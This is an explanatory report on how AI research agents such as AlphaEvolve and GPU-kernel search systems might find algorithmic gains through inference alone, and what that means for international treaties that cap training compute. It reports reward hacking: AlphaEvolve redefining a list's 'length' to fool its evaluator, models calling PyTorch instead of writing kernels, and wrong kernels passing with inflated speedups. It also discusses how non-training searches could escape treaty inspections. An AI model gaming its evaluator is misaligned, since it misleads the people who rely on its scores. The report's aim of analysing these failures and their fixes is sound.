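# AI research agents on inference hardware and the algorithmic improvements they find

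## How running AI models can lower the cost of training better ones

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next word of a text. After each prediction, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly, and this repeats over trillions of words. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question. The chips compute the answer using the weights, which don't change. Training and inference are both almost entirely arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to set its weights.

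Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to the development of more capable AI.

Algorithmic improvements include better training recipes and faster kernels. The training recipe is the full set of choices behind a model, including its architecture (how the weights connect), the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights), the order and mix of the data, and the learning rates. It also includes post-training, the further training after the main run, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check. Kernels are small, lower-level programs that each carry out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. A better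 recipe produces the same model with fewer FLOP, or a better model with the same number. A faster kernel usually performs the same number of FLOP in less time.

Some proposals for an international agreement on AI would limit training but allow inference to continue. Barnett describes a regime in which states ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, and keep using their existing models. Continued use reduces the agreement's economic harm and makes it easier to accept politically. A draft treaty from the same institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), allows clusters above 16 H100-equivalents (the capacity of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) only inside monitored facilities. It requires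 approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

AI models can now do research during inference, which is a problem for any limit on training. A research agent is a language model with tools. It proposes a change to a program or training recipe, writes the code, runs a test, reads the result and tries again, for hours or days. If one of those attempts makes training cheaper, the improvement is a file of code or a paragraph of explanation that also works on other chips elsewhere. Barnett worries that models able to automate AI research "could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone". How effective a training limit would remain depends on how large the gains are and on what the agents need to find them.

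### Effective compute

Researchers express the value of an algorithmic improvement as if it were extra hardware:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is measured relative to the methods of a reference date, which count as 1. If a rule caps every training run at 10²⁴ FLOP and methods become three times as efficient, a run at the cap can produce a model that previously required 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To hold capability where it was, the authorities would have to cut the cap to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

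*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending on it, and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to tenfold a year. An agreement that held the stock of chips constant would remove the hardware and spending factors but leave the algorithmic one.

The factor of three goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each with a score for how well it predicts standard texts, and started from a known regularity, the scaling law

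L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the prediction error, N the number of weights, D the amount of training text, and the other letters constants. They then let each weight and each word of text count for more as the years pass, so that a model of 2020 with N weights performs like an older model with a larger N. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of the two "effective" quantities add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, which is a little under threefold a year. It covers pre-training (the main run) only. Over the same years the plain increase in physical compute contributed more to performance than the better methods did.

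The identity also implicitly assumes that a new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training old and new designs side by side. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations together gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over a decade. Most of the difference comes from scale, because the advantage of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, grows with the size of the run. At 2023 compute levels, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, accepts the direction of this result but notes that the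 experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP and that the paper extrapolates over five orders of magnitude from there.

If gains mostly appear at large scale, a treaty that sets a low cap on training also blocks much of the benefit of new methods. But the methods of the past decade may favour large runs because the people who developed them were planning for ever larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this possibility and adds that researchers with a fixed compute budget might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Such algorithms would make the cap less effective at limiting the benefit of new methods.

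### How fast efficiency has grown

The historical estimate is threefold a year, and most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many different tests on a single scale to compare models across years. Its main result, as Epoch AI tabulates it, is about sixfold a year, with intervals from 2× to 50× across families of models. Anson Ho's own guess in the Epoch AI essay, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He is quite uncertain about it. One of his earlier papers falsely assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that correcting for this could make growth as much as nine times slower.

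MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, gives the highest figures. It estimates how quickly the smallest training run that reaches a given test score has shrunk. Across a series of scores between 2023 and 2025, the median was 16× a year and the weighted average was near 60×. On LessWrong, where the paper appeared in full, a commenter objected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. When Scher excluded them, the median stayed at 16× and the average fell to 44×, and the commenter withdrew that claim. The complaint that the estimates are unreliable is harder to dismiss, since the yearly rates for separate scores ranged from about 2× to about 30,000×. Still, the same commenter thought 3× was too low for this kind of progress, and made a forecast for September 2026 that implied the required training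 run would shrink nearly thirteenfold in one year. Scher himself expected 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

"This kind of progress" is catch-up, the falling cost of training a model to match what an existing one can do. Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods alone would bring to the best models if compute stayed fixed. Catch-up is probably faster, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. Producing the large model's outputs is ordinary inference, so under an agreement that limited the size of training runs but left today's best models running, distillation could bring permitted runs closer to matching those models. Distillation alone would not produce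 a model better than the one it learned from.

At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible. The results imply a gain of about 1.6× a year, after allowing for the gains methods had already made since 2019. The training data are fixed, so this figure excludes gains from better data, which Epoch AI's essay suggests may be the larger part of recent progress. A rough allowance for data raises the estimate to about 2.2× a year.

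All these rates concern training, but the number of research agents that a facility can run depends on how quickly the inference compute needed for a given piece of work falls. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that it falls by about 3.2× a year, based on the prices of open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Because the data are thin, he pools this with three training-side estimates and arrives at 2.5×, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. Using less inference compute per task allows more agents to run on the same chips, and more agents may find further savings. In Tadepalli's calibration, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Anything above 2 would let this process sustain itself, provided that the models also become able to do a growing share of the research.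 The 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 5.7, however, so the true value could be below 2. His model also leaves out the compute that experiments use, which matters a great deal for an agreement about chips.

### What it costs to test an idea

An agent can write down an idea for the price of a few pages of output. Finding out whether the idea works may cost almost nothing, or it may cost a training run. Searches fall into three kinds on this measure:

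- (a) timing searches, which run a program and clock it;
- (b) replay searches, which try a rule on stored model outputs;
- (c) training searches, which train a model to see whether it improves.

A timing search usually targets a kernel. The agent rewrites the kernel, tests that the new version gives the same results as the old one, and times it to see whether it is faster, all without changing any weights. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two well-documented open models and found that 9 of them had needed negligible FLOP to develop, typically because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work. Innovations that need negligible FLOP can still require a lot of hardware, since a method for spreading training over many chips has to be tested on many chips.

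Timing searches can yield only limited gains, because a chip cannot be more than fully busy. Gundlach estimates that gains of this sort contributed a factof only about 1.1 in the speedrun between 2024 and 2026, and perhaps 2.25 over the five years before, based on very noisy data. Gundlach adds that faster attention kernels and similar work often also matter because they make large models practical to train at all.

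A replay search needs a store of past answers, such as a hundred answers from a model to each of a thousand questions, all marked right or wrong. An agent can use this store to test rules for using the model, such as taking the majority answer, stopping as soon as five answers agree, or passing the question to a larger model when the small one's answers disagree. Each test means rereading the file, which an ordinary processor does in seconds. A good rule makes inference better or cheaper with the same weights. The agent can also use stored answers for a first screening of rules that select outputs as training data, although only training will show whether the resulting model is better.

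The remaining ideas, such as a new optimiser, a different architecture or another method of post-training, can't be judged without training something, but the training can be small. Speedrun entrants use eight H100s and a model with about 124 million active weights. Training such a model on ten billion word-pieces of text takes roughly 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, less than a thousandth of the level at which the draft treaty would require approval. Such small runs provide weaker evidence, however. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, says that some of its winning tricks are unlikely to carry over to larger models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

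Inspectors would find some of these searches easier to detect than others. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification points out that most chips that run AI models can also train them, so a state that claims to use its chips only for inference has to prove it. The proposed checks include logs of what the chips did, repeat runs of a sample of that work on trusted hardware, and readings of power draw and network traffic. These checks mainly detect whether training took place. A training search includes training runs they could detect, even if those runs are small and scattered. Timing and replay searches involve no training runs, so a facility could host them around the clock and truthfully report that it had trained nothing. To catch those, inspectors would need to know what the models were working on, or to control which models the chips may run.

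## AlphaEvolve: evolutionary search over programs at Google

AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models rewrite a program thousands of times while an automatic test scores each version. The better versions become the starting points for more rewriting, a method called evolutionary search. In May 2025, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced the system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) described it at greater length in a white paper of the same title. Google DeepMind has used the system to speed up the training of its own Gemini models. Running a search takes inference plus whatever computing the test needs.

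### How the search works

The user starts a search with an initial program and an evaluator. Comments in the initial program mark the blocks that the system may change. The program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The evaluator, which the models can't edit, is usually a Python function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. For instance, if the aim is to find the largest graph with a certain property, the evaluator runs the candidate to produce a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. The user can also supply background material, such as equations or research papers.

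The system then repeats five steps without further help:

1. The prompt sampler picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, adds a few other programs as inspiration, and writes a prompt containing the code, the scores and the instructions.
2. A Gemini model proposes a change. The 2025 version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, supplied many ideas, and the slower and stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied an occasional better one.
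3. The model writes its change as a search-and-replace edit, giving the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place. The system applies the edit to the parent to make a new program.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it. It can begin with small, easy tests, so that bad candidates drop out before the expensive ones.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score and output.

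Many of these cycles run in parallel. A search that always chose the top scorer as the parent would soon produce only slight variants of one program, so the database combines ideas from two older methods. MAP-elites groups programs by traits such as length and keeps the best of each group, and island models divide the programs into populations that evolve largely apart. Both let an unusual program survive long enough for a later edit to make it good. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several metrics often improved results on the one they cared about, perhaps because programs that do well in different ways give the models more varied examples.

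The compute a search needs depends heavily on the evaluator. An evaluator may need only seconds on one device, but Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on a single candidate. They illustrate the system with an evaluator that trains an image classifier. At 100 hours each, fully evaluating 2,000 candidates would take 200,000 compute-hours, although the early tests would remove many of them sooner.

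AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from a language model, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve works on whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of samples, and can run its evaluations for hours on AI chips. It also benefits from larger language models, which FunSearch did not, partly because its prompts contain far more information, such as earlier results and written explanations.

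Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time on two mathematical problems. Results got worse when every prompt started from the initial program or when prompts lacked background. They also got worse when only a small model wrote the edits, which was tested on just one of the problems. Stronger models therefore improve the search. If an agreement allowed models already in use to keep running, their quality would affect how much such searches could find.

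### The results of May 2025

| Result | Compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster on average; training time down 1% | A rule written by Google's experts | Google's own figures, unchecked |
| FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster | Code that a compiler had already optimised | Google's own figure, unchecked |
| 0.7% of Google's computing recovered | The scheduling rule then in use | Google's own figure, unchecked |
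| Simpler arithmetic circuit for a TPU, Google's AI chip | A highly optimised existing circuit | Google's chip designers validated it |
| 4×4 complex matrices multiplied in 48 multiplications | 49, by a method from 1969 | Published in full, so anyone can check it |

The matrix-multiplication result is a rule for choosing tile sizes. Large matrices don't fit into a chip's fast memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles and processes these in turn. The best tile size depends on the chip and on the shape of the matrices. Engineers had either written a rule by hand or run a new search for every shape. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that chooses the tile size for any shape, and the evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs. Google collected shapes from the kernel's users, used half in the search and kept the other half to test whether the rule generalized. The rule only decides how to divide the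 work, so a bad one can slow the kernel but can't make its answer wrong. Google now uses the rule in production. The search took days and replaced engineering work that took several months according to the white paper, or weeks according to the announcement.

FlashAttention is a widely used kernel for attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate the words of a text to one another. The search edited the low-level code that a compiler produces, which engineers rarely edit by hand. The evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts later confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs. The search sped up both the kernel and the code around it, the latter by 15%. Google ran this search for a model that it serves on GPUs, so the speedup lowers the cost of inference but doesn't shorten training.

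The scheduling rule decides which server should take a new job. Let c be the share of a server's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives each server the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and sends the job to the highest scorer. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal. A server on which the job would take 40% of both scores −2.8, while one on which it would take 10% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory scores about −9.0. The second server would be left with plenty of processor capacity and too little memory for anyone to use it. Google tested the rule in a simulator built from past workloads, then on more recent workloads that the search had not seen, and measured the 0.7% after installing it everywhere. That makes it one of the better-supported company figures, but the rule suits Google's own mix of jobs and concerns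 processors and memory, so it probably does little for AI training.

AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from the circuit's description, but Novikov and colleagues report that the software that later turns such descriptions into hardware had independently found the same bits. The circuit result is therefore weaker than it sounds, and Google DeepMind's announcement left out this overlap.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications. The method taught in schools uses 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices in 7 multiplications instead of 8. His method can be used twice on a 4×4 matrix by treating it as a 2×2 arrangement of smaller ones, which takes 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years nobody improved on this with a method that works for complex numbers and extends to larger matrices in the same way. An earlier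 Google DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47, but only in binary arithmetic.

AlphaEvolve evolved programs that searched for the 48 steps, rather than writing the steps itself. These programs adjust a large set of numbers little by little until they describe a valid way of multiplying. AlphaEvolve started from a standard method, and 15 successive edits to the method's optimiser, starting values and measure of error produced a program that found the 48 steps. The evaluator rounded the numbers to whole or half values so that the result would be exact.

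In this form the algorithm has little direct value for AI, because it relies on complex multiplications, each of which takes three or four real ones, while neural networks use real numbers. The 1% saving in Gemini's training comes from the tiling rule, not this algorithm. The algorithm is more useful as evidence of what the search can do, since it shows that models available in 2025 could find something that specialists had looked for and missed. On more than 50 other open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%, often by a very small amount.

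### From a 23% faster kernel to 1% less training time

Suppose a kernel takes a share f of total training time and becomes s times as fast. It then needs f/s of the old total, and the saving is

f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the part in brackets is 0.187, so a saving of 0.01 implies f = 0.01/0.187, or about 5%. The 1% is presumably rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The new tiling rule doesn't affect the other 95% or so of training time, so training would get only about 5% shorter even if the kernel took no time.

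When one kernel takes up most of an operation's running time, a large speedup to the kernel speeds up the whole operation almost as much. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In one of its basic operations, a single kernel took 9.4 of 10 milliseconds. AlphaEvolve cut the kernel to 3.5 milliseconds and the whole operation to about 4, making the operation 2.5 times as fast. Training a large model spreads its time over many kernels, so one search can't speed up training by a similar amount.

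A 1% saving is also small compared with other improvements in AI methods. At the historical rate of threefold a year, methods improve by 1% in about three days. Halving the training time would take about 69 such savings, each cutting 1% of the remaining time. Some would be easy to find, since researchers can use a rule for one kernel to decide where to look in the next, but each kernel gets harder to improve as it approaches the limits of the chip. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each round of improvement, from a discovery to a better version of AlphaEvolve, takes months.

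The effect of a faster kernel on an AI agreement also depends on how the agreement measures its limit. A faster kernel shortens a training run without reducing the FLOP it uses, so it doesn't let developers get more out of a run under a FLOP cap. It does let a fixed stock of chips perform more FLOP in a year. If a state left the agreement and began a forbidden training run, the tiling rule would shorten that run by about 1%.

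### The report of May 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year after the announcement, describes much wider use. The laboratory now regularly uses the system in designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what a chip's small, fast memory should keep, work that had taken people months. It also made Google's Spanner database do 20% less extra writing to storage for each request. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, says that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit so "counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next TPUs, though the report doesn't make clear whether this circuit is new or the one from 2025.

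Companies outside Google use AlphaEvolve too. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models and improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, made both training and running its models of atomic forces about four times as fast. By the formula above, Klarna's doubled training speed means the changes affected at least half of the training time, which is ten times the share of Google's kernel. The gain in quality suggests that the search changed the model or its training recipe as well as the speed of the code.

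These are the largest training gains attributed to AlphaEvolve, but they are hard to interpret because Google DeepMind and its customers supplied the figures without an outside check, and the report doesn't describe the original code. Doubling the speed of a program that nobody had tuned is a much smaller achievement than cutting Gemini's training time by 1%, since specialists already work on that full time. Companies with ordinary code could therefore see big gains even if gains at the frontier are small. The 2026 report gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% from 2025 remains the only public measure of AlphaEvolve's effect on a leading model.

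### What the search changes in a program

A higher score can come from a new algorithm, better-chosen numbers in an old one, or a weakness in the test. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes by recording whole searches. They couldn't record AlphaEvolve's searches because it is closed, but others have built open systems on the same principle. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three of them. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

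Pelleriti and colleagues ran four open systems with five language models on 16 tasks, six from mathematics and ten from programming contests. They recorded 121 searches of 100 rounds each. A typical search made 134 calls to a language model, using about 1.7 million input tokens and half a million output tokens in total. They then used a language model to label every edit with one or more of nine types, such as fixing a bug, changing a number or replacing the core of the algorithm. Its labels exactly matched a human's for about three-quarters of a sample of 200 edits.

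Changing numbers was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to help. Edits that added or removed an outside software library had 3.6 times the odds of raising the score compared with other edits, although there were only 104 of them. Edits that replaced the core of the algorithm had about 1.6 times the odds. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same chain of edits, usually about five rounds before. This share rose during 118 of the 121 searches.

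The most informative test measured how much of the improvement was only tuning. The team took 36 programs from the middle of searches, kept their structure fixed, and adjusted a handful of numbers in each by Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the results so far to choose the next values to try. After only 24 trials, 22 of the 36 programs had improved. Of the 15 that the team compared with the best result of the full search, 13 matched or beat it. In one geometry problem, the search scored 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning a program from the middle of that search gave 0.886.

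In these mathematical tasks, the models seem to find a useful structure fairly early and spend many of the later rounds on adjustments that ordinary software can make with less compute. An operator could stop the search early, tune the result and save much of the inference. Some of the gains would also remain available under a ban on research agents, because Bayesian optimisation can tune an existing structure without a language model. The early rounds of evolution are still needed to produce that structure. In their own tests, Novikov and colleagues found that building on earlier programs worked better than starting over each time, though they tested only two problems.

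Some of the improvement was also false. In the programming contests, the search had access to scores on public tests but not on the private tests that decide the real result. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 searches on the private tests. In 9 of them, the final program did worse than the initial one even though its public score had gone up, and one lost 1,610 rating points. Google's tiling rule is less likely to have this problem because Google tested it on shapes that were not used in the search, and its scheduling rule continued to work in real data centres. There is no similar evidence for the customers' figures in the 2026 report.

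These searches were much shorter than AlphaEvolve's, and none of them aimed at faster kernels or better training recipes, where the amount of mere tuning could be different. But choosing tile sizes is itself a tuning problem, and AlphaEvolve added a rule that removes the need to repeat the tuning for each new shape.

### The work of writing an evaluator

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. If assessing a result takes a person's judgement or a laboratory experiment, the loop has no automatic score for selecting programs. The system can have a language model grade qualities such as simplicity, but its developers haven't optimised it for problems that depend mainly on such grades. Google Cloud customers must likewise supply working code and the metrics for judging it, according to the customer guide, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

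A good evaluator for a kernel is fairly easy to specify, as the encryption project shows. Gorantala and colleagues rejected every candidate that failed to compile, gave a wrong answer on test inputs or weakened the encryption below a standard level of security. They scored the rest by running time on a real TPU. They timed the full operation as well as its parts, because speeding up one part can slow the movement of data around it. The search ran on a hundred TPUs and within 24 hours found versions of three operations that were 2.5, 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast as the best human-made code. A programmer still reviewed the winning code before adding it to the library. Proving automatically that new code is equivalent to the old remains, in the paper's words, "an unsolved research problem".

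In mathematics, the evaluator takes more work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research for three months. The mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each, because the first version of a problem was rarely the right one. One of them wanted to cover all the points of a shape with as few planes as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions did not show whether the search was getting closer. The mathematician and a developer discussed giving partial credit for nearly complete solutions, with a heavy penalty for whatever was missing, even though a 99% solution to this problem may look nothing like a full one.

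Reward hacking, in which a program raises its score without doing what the user wanted, was common. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant, so the evaluator measured the wrong thing. One mathematician found that apparent progress in a search often came from reward hacking. Users had to run repeated short trials to close such loopholes before starting a full search, which can involve thousands of model calls over several days.

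The version that the mathematicians used already automates part of this work. An assistant turns a plain description into an initial program and an evaluator, and a second model looks for known kinds of reward hacking. One participant said that without the assistant they "would have never really gotten anywhere." But the participants could contact AlphaEvolve's developers directly, and Bäuerle and colleagues built the interface they were studying, so the results don't show how well people would manage alone. The models still missed loopholes often enough that experts had to inspect promising results themselves.

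In AI research, a training recipe has an obvious score, the finished model's error on text it hasn't seen, and the code to measure it takes little time to write. The difficulty is that each measurement requires a training run, which takes a lot of compute. This helps explain why AlphaEvolve's best-documented gains for Gemini are in kernels, which can be tested without one.

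## Search for faster GPU kernels and serving software

Kernels are a popular target for automatic search because testing one does not require a training run. Since early 2025, many groups besides Google DeepMind have built search systems specifically for kernels. Most of these systems use commercial language models and ordinary GPUs, and several groups have published their code.

### How a kernel search works

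Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026), in *KernelFoundry*, describe a typical system, which they built at the chip company Intel. The user supplies a reference implementation, usually a few lines written with PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. The reference gives correct answers but may be slow. The system then repeats a loop like AlphaEvolve's, with tests designed for kernels:

1. It assembles a prompt from the reference, a description of the chip, and earlier kernels with their test results.
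2. A language model writes new candidates, eight per round in the main experiments.
3. A compiler translates each candidate into instructions for the chip. A candidate that doesn't compile scores 0.
4. The system runs the others on the same inputs as the reference. A candidate passes if 99% of its output numbers are within 1% of the reference's. One that fails scores 0.1.
5. The system times the candidates that pass, with at least a second of warm-up and at least another second of measurement. A kernel that only matches PyTorch's speed scores 0.75, and one at least twice as fast scores 1.
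6. The best candidates go into an archive, which supplies the parents for the next round.

The archive uses the MAP-elites method, as AlphaEvolve's database does, but with traits chosen for kernels. Its grid has 64 cells, with four levels for each of three traits: how kernels use the chip's memory, how far their algorithm departs from the reference, and how their parallel threads coordinate. KernelFoundry also records which moves across the grid have raised scores and turns them into advice for the model. One piece of advice was to keep small blocks of results in the chip's fastest memory, and the next kernel was 7% faster.

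After the last round, the model rewrites the best kernel with adjustable settings, such as tile sizes, and the system tries the combinations. On 40 tasks, this added only about 3% to the average speed-up, so the earlier rounds had mostly found good settings.

The search takes little chip time or money. At the minimum settings, timing 320 candidates takes about 11 minutes on one chip. In a version with 160 candidates per kernel, OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, processed and wrote about 2.6 million tokens (word-pieces) for $5.74. The newer GPT-5.4 would cost $17.34. A weak model costs less but often fails. With GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, the search found no correct kernel for 7 of 20 tasks.

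The same test works for training kernels, because it needs only sample inputs and the reference's outputs. Wiedemann and colleagues searched for kernels for four operations from the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust the weights.

### What KernelBench measures

Most of these systems report results on *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks on three levels: single operations, short sequences of operations, and whole model architectures. A sequence allows fusion, which means doing several operations in one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to be written to the chip's main memory and read back.

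The benchmark's score is

fast_p = share of tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as the baseline

Suppose a system finds correct kernels for 80 of 100 tasks. If 60 of those kernels are faster than the baseline, and 20 of those 60 are more than twice as fast, the system's fast_1 is 60% and its fast_2 is 20%.

Ouyang and colleagues claim that progress on KernelBench translates directly into faster practical kernels. This is doubtful because the usual baseline is PyTorch's "eager" mode, which runs operations one at a time and uses some processor time to start each one. Companies that train or serve large models already use much faster code for their main operations.

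Average speed-ups can also mislead. On 111 KernelBench tasks, KernelFoundry's kernels were on average 2.32 times as fast as PyTorch, but the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a few very large values, was only 1.38. There was no speed-up on about 29% of the tasks.

Wiedemann and colleagues used only 111 of the 250 tasks because they excluded those that an earlier team had listed as flawed. In some flawed tasks, the output hardly depends on the input, so a kernel can skip most of the computation and still pass. In others, the reference code is inefficient and easy to beat. Wiedemann and colleagues consider parts of this filter too strict, and a looser version would have kept 223 tasks.

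### Gains over expert code

Two other systems from 2026 search differently. *K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) separates planning from coding. A language model keeps a tree of plans, such as processing several attention heads together, and gives each plan a priority. The system writes code for the most promising plan until seven attempts in a row bring no improvement, and then the model revises the tree. This makes the system less likely to discard a good plan because the first attempt at coding it had a bug.

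In *KernelBrain*, Che and Peng (2026) reduce the amount of testing instead. Their system starts with 20 to 30 varied candidates and times each one briefly. It then measures the survivors more carefully, and only 10% to 19% of the original candidates reach the final stage.

| System | Tasks | Baseline | Search budget per kernel | Speed relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelFoundry, Wiedemann and colleagues | 111 from KernelBench | PyTorch | 40 rounds of 8 candidates, then 2 rounds of tuning | 2.32× on average (geometric mean 1.38×) |
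| K-Search, Cao and colleagues | 4 kernels for serving language models | FlashInfer, a library by expert engineers | 120 candidates | 0.56× on average |
| KernelBrain, Che and Peng | 6 common operations | PyTorch | Up to 30 minutes | 0.76× to 6.72× |

K-Search's kernels were 2.1 times as fast on average as those from OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, and 14.3 times as fast on one task. This headline result is much more flattering than the paper's table, which shows that on that task K-Search reached 44% of the expert code's speed and OpenEvolve about 3%. K-Search did better on an operation from protein-structure prediction, where its kernel took 1,030 microseconds, against 1,074 for the best entry in a public contest. Cao and colleagues timed their kernel themselves because the contest had closed.

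KernelBrain's largest gain, 6.72×, was on an unusual convolution with 242 separate groups of channels. One search produced a matrix-vector multiplication kernel that was 5.3 times as fast as the starting kernel but no faster than PyTorch. A fused layer built around a matrix multiplication stayed slower than PyTorch at every size tested.

Intel found a similar pattern when it compared KernelFoundry's kernels with oneDNN, its own expert library. With a hint from a human, KernelFoundry wrote a version of softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, that ran 1.7 times as fast as the library's. But its matrix multiplication ran at only 35% of the library's speed. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in training a transformer, and engineers have tuned it for years. AlphaEvolve improved a matrix multiplication kernel at Google, but it did so by changing one rule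 in expert code rather than writing a kernel from scratch.

Large gains are most likely in operations that few people have tuned, but these usually take up a small part of the running time. KernelFoundry made one operation in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, 7.9 times as fast within ten rounds. This cut the time for a full pass through the model from 0.413 to 0.38 seconds, or 8%.

Du, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *Kernel-Smith* that code from their search was accepted into SGLang and LMDeploy, two widely used programs for serving language models. They also trained a model to improve kernels, and report that it achieved a higher average speed-up on KernelBench than Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.0 Pro did in the same search. A ban on further training would prevent that specialisation, but KernelFoundry, K-Search and KernelBrain all use existing models without further training.

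### Wrong kernels that pass the test

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolves kernels for Nvidia chips, and published many of the kernels it had found. Wiedemann and colleagues later ran 229 of these, the fastest for each task, through stricter tests, and 53 failed. Some of the 53 may have been only slightly inaccurate, so the failures don't prove that the search had exploited the original test. But Sakana's researchers have since published a more robust benchmark, robust-kbench, which Wiedemann and colleagues cite among the studies showing that incorrect kernels can pass a test with apparent speed-ups of up to 50×.

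Du and colleagues describe a clear case of reward hacking. Models that were supposed to write a kernel sometimes called PyTorch's built-in operation instead. The output was correct because PyTorch had computed it, so the candidate passed, running at about the reference's speed. Their evaluator now checks during the run that the generated kernel actually executes. They found a milder problem in strong commercial models, which sometimes rewrote only a trivial step such as an addition. These kernels passed every test but were of little use to an engineer, and the team discovered the problem only by reading the code.

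Later evaluators also apply stricter numerical tests. KernelBench's original test accepted an absolute error of 0.01, so a kernel could output 0 where the right answer was 0.005 and still pass. *The FM Agent* (2025) cut the tolerance to 0.0001. It also raised warm-up runs from 1 to 32 and timed runs from 10 to 128, because a search that keeps the fastest of many candidates otherwise tends to keep the ones with lucky timings.

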